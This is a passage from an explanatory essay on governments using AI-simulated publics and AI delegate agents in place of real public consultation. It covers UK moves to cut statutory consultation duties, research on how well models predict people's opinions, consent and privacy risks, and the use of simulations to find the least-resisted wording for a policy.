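No court or agency seems to have ruled on whether simulated replies can satisfy either law, but the wording of both suggests that they can't. The Act behind the Haringey case required councils to consult the "persons" likely to have an interest in the scheme, and the American law refers to "interested persons". A simulated persona has no interest in the outcome. The second Gunning principle also requires the government to give reasons for its proposal, which would serve no purpose if only its own software read them.

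Officials may still use a simulation alongside a consultation, or where they have no duty to consult. If a department relied on simulated support to justify a proposal, it would probably have to disclose this, since people can't respond intelligently to evidence they don't know about. American courts have often required agencies to reveal the studies behind a rule.

The closest official guidance is about software that sends comments to the government. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended ways to manage mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Its advice doesn't cover agencies that generate the public's input themselves.

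### The British plan to consult less

On 26 March 2026 British ministers announced that they would make it harder to add consultation duties to new laws and would look for existing duties to remove. In a pilot, AI had found 131 consultation requirements in ten pieces of legislation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers rip up consultation culture*. The AI searches the statute book and doesn't simulate anybody. When asked what criteria the AI would use to decide which requirements should go, the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds answered that it only identifies them and that ministers decide (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Consultation*, 2026).

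In September, ministers in Andy Burnham's new government went further. Their letter to colleagues, HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), made it the default for ministers to decide and act without consulting. Departments should consult formally only where a statute requires it, where skipping it would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. They should consider each case afresh even if they have promised to consult. Ministers also want Parliament to repeal most of the existing statutory duties to consult.

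The Cabinet Office's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026) puts the number of duties to consult at about 7,000 and gives examples of delay. Adding folic acid to flour took seven extra years because of duplicate consultations, and between 2019 and 2023 the government consulted the public three times about microchipping cats, including on the legal definition of a cat.

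Kumar-Banerjee doubts that the proposals will change much, because it isn't clear that they narrow any of the four situations in which a duty arises. Repeals would narrow them, but they need Acts of Parliament. In response to the March plan, Spotlight on Corruption objected in *The government’s plans for consultations could threaten public trust in politics* (2026) that 72% of people already feel powerless to influence decisions that affect them. Dzimwasha and Hodgkin supported the review in *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, but argued that good policy still needs meaningful engagement.

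The plan does not involve replacing people with simulations. The September letter calls for "more participatory policymaking", with officials involving a wider range of people earlier and more directly, and the government promised to set out its vision for this in the autumn. The new guidance had still not arrived by 24 October, according to Consultation Guru's *Do we REALLY want a ‘Minister for Not Listening’?* (2026). If departments stop consulting before they have another way to hear from people, a cheap simulation will be an obvious substitute.

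### The case for simulating people

Politicians often misjudge what the public thinks. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American state politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative the public is. In Britain, members of Parliament consistently underestimate support for net zero plans, according to research cited in JUST's *Why public participation must be the bedrock of devolution* (2026).

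Listening to the people who come forward may make this worse. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudged opinion partly because Republican citizens were more likely to contact them. Einstein, Palmer and Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). They found that the people who spoke were older, more often men and more often homeowners than other voters, and that most opposed the new housing under discussion. In Haringey, fewer than 4% of the households on the benefit replied, even if every reply came from a different one of them. A simulated public can at least include people who don't respond to consultations.

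A simulation can also be useful without being better than a consultation, because many drafts get neither a consultation nor a poll. Ministers keep some measures secret until they announce them, and some decisions are too urgent or too minor to ask the public about. The September letter will probably increase the number of decisions made without asking the public. If a simulated carer's answers reveal that a form is impossible to fill in on a phone, the official can fix it, and real carers benefit without losing any right they had.

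### How far the case holds

The studies compare politicians' guesses about public opinion with surveys of real people, so the information that would correct their mistakes already exists. Supplying it may not be enough, and politicians who ignore real survey results have little reason to trust simulated ones. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 legislators a dashboard that showed their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards.

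The people who don't reply to consultations are often the ones simulations predict worst, such as those with less education or no work. A random sample of real people would correct this imbalance in replies better than simulation would, and so would a citizens' jury, whose organisers select members to reflect the population. The JUST article was written by someone who has supported more than 500 people, from activists to sceptics, through 17 climate juries and assemblies.

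In a consultation, unlike a poll, a few well-explained replies can matter more than the totals. Haringey exempted disabled people from the cut partly because of the replies, although its form asked only whether some groups should keep their full support and left people to name them. Mass campaigns make replies harder to weigh, since a council might receive 500 identical emails overnight. The Consultation Institute's *Gunning* warns that deleting them breaches the fourth principle and that treating each as independent evidence distorts the analysis. It recommends counting every submission but grouping the content.

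AI can also make it faster to consult real people. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the UK housing ministry, describes PlanAI, which summarises residents' replies about local development plans. In a first trial, it cut analysis time from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. It can't shorten the weeks people need to respond, and it wouldn't have prevented the folic acid delay, which came from consulting more than once.

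Simulation is harder to argue against when a draft would otherwise not be tested at all. But under the September letter, consultation often depends on ministers seeing a good case for it, and a reassuring simulation makes that case look weaker. A department could reduce this risk by deciding whether to consult before it runs the simulation.

### Consent and personal data

In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) call replacing real people with simulated ones "simulation without participation". They worry most about what they call representational authority. If a system predicts that a community would accept a policy, officials may treat the prediction as the community's own answer, especially when real participation would be slower, more expensive or more likely to produce resistance.

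They also describe "shadow twins", which are models of people built without their knowledge or meaningful consent. The AI versions of ministers that Nostrada.ai sells may fit this description, although politicians have a weaker complaint than most people because the company says it uses their public statements. Personas made from census percentages describe nobody in particular. The objection is strongest for digital twins of ordinary people. Someone who joined a focus group years ago agreed to a conversation, but probably didn't expect a tool such as Echo to generate new opinions from it.

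Existing law covers little of this. European data protection law lets people see and correct data about themselves, but a simulated answer isn't stored as a record they could correct. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect an individual, but a simulated public influences policy without making decisions about any one person. Research ethics rules may not apply if the government treats the simulation as routine administration. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want separate consent for collecting data, modelling a person and running simulations, as well as a way to dispute the results. They argue from hypothetical cases and don't measure how often any of this happens.

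Giving a model people's personal records also seems to improve its predictions less than one might expect. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) used two surveys, one of 1,000 Americans and the other of 1,513. They gave each model eight of a person's answers and had it predict the others. In some runs they added the person's own demographic record, with 15 facts such as age, religion and income. In others they added a randomly chosen person's record, a census record or an invented persona. They tested eleven open models on both surveys and three commercial ones on the first.

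Giving the typical open model a person's own record reduced the error in individual predictions by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. The record improved estimates for the whole population by less than one point, about as much as a census record or an invented persona did. Without any record, the population estimates misplaced between 22% and 51% of answers, while a conventional statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions misplaced about 2%.

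Using people's real records raised the share of real group differences that the typical model reproduced from 22.6% to 41.8% in the first survey. But the model was mostly responding to the labels in the prompts. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments outside a pension than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. When Wang and colleagues swapped people's records, the predictions differed by 51 points between the income labels, but by only 2 points between people's actual income groups.

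The models were least accurate on religion and ethnic origin, which European law treats as especially sensitive. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to think that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven open models predicted that atheists were more likely to think so. People in these groups would therefore give up their most sensitive information for some of the least accurate predictions of their views.

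Removing names doesn't make the records anonymous. In the first survey's public data, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of the people, the eight answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. A ministry that only wants a national total can avoid much of this risk by leaving the records out of the prompt. Two of the commercial models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra, made better use of the real record, but using them means sending that record to an outside company.

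### Finding the wording that people resist least

Most of these problems shrink as simulations get more accurate, but greater accuracy could also make it easier for a ministry to find the description of a policy that people will resist least, without improving the policy. Suppose a simulation shows 45% support for a road charge when it is called a "driving charge" and 56% when it is called a "clean air contribution". Keeping the first name but exempting carers who drive to their patients would raise support to 52%. The ministry could get more support by changing the name, at no cost, and carers would still have to pay the charge.

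Haringey's letter shows how well wording can suppress objections without any AI. It told households in bold type that the new scheme "will directly affect" their support, as if the council had no choice, and hardly anyone suggested another way to find the money. The Supreme Court could examine the letter because the council had sent it to 36,000 households. If a ministry tries 200 phrasings on a simulated public and publishes one, nobody outside the ministry sees the other 199.

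Governments and parties have long tested messages on real people, and a clearer explanation often helps the public. Jennifer Stromer-Galley told Karpas that campaigns are always looking for technology that will find the right message for the right audience. Simulation makes this search cheaper and removes the participants, who might have complained about it. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that regulators should assess a system's power to influence people separately from its accuracy, because an accurate model of what persuades someone may be more dangerous than a poor one. A department could limit the danger by recording which objections led it to change the policy and which led it to change only the wording.

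### Sending an AI representative instead

Delegation is an alternative in which people instruct an AI to speak for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built to try it. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join debates while the user is away, write an opinion in their name and rank the statements other agents propose. A voting method compares the statements in pairs to find the one with the broadest support.

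The user can read, edit or withdraw anything the agent has written, and changes immediately affect the group's result. Each week, the user gets an email about the agent's action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. People in an ordinary simulation have none of these controls and may not know that the simulation exists.

Of 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but some evidence suggests that the agents didn't always reflect their users. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity was 0.745 compared with 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions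 in the similarity comparison came from topic interviews, and users who take the time for an interview may hold more distinctive views anyway.

The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, giving average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. A score of 2 means the statement gives a direction but no specifics.

Eight out of 91 is a larger share than answered Haringey's forms. But a household that ignored the council's letter had no opinion recorded in its name, whereas a user who ignores the weekly email leaves the agent's opinion standing as their own. Editing the agent's notes also changes only what it writes in future, so it doesn't correct what the agent wrote in past debates.

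A reply that someone tells an agent to send seems closer to a solicitor's letter than to a simulation, so it has a better chance of counting as a real response to a consultation. No court seems to have decided this either. A government could require owners to approve their agents' opinions before it accepts them, but it would then mostly hear from people with the time to check, which is the problem that delegation was supposed to solve.
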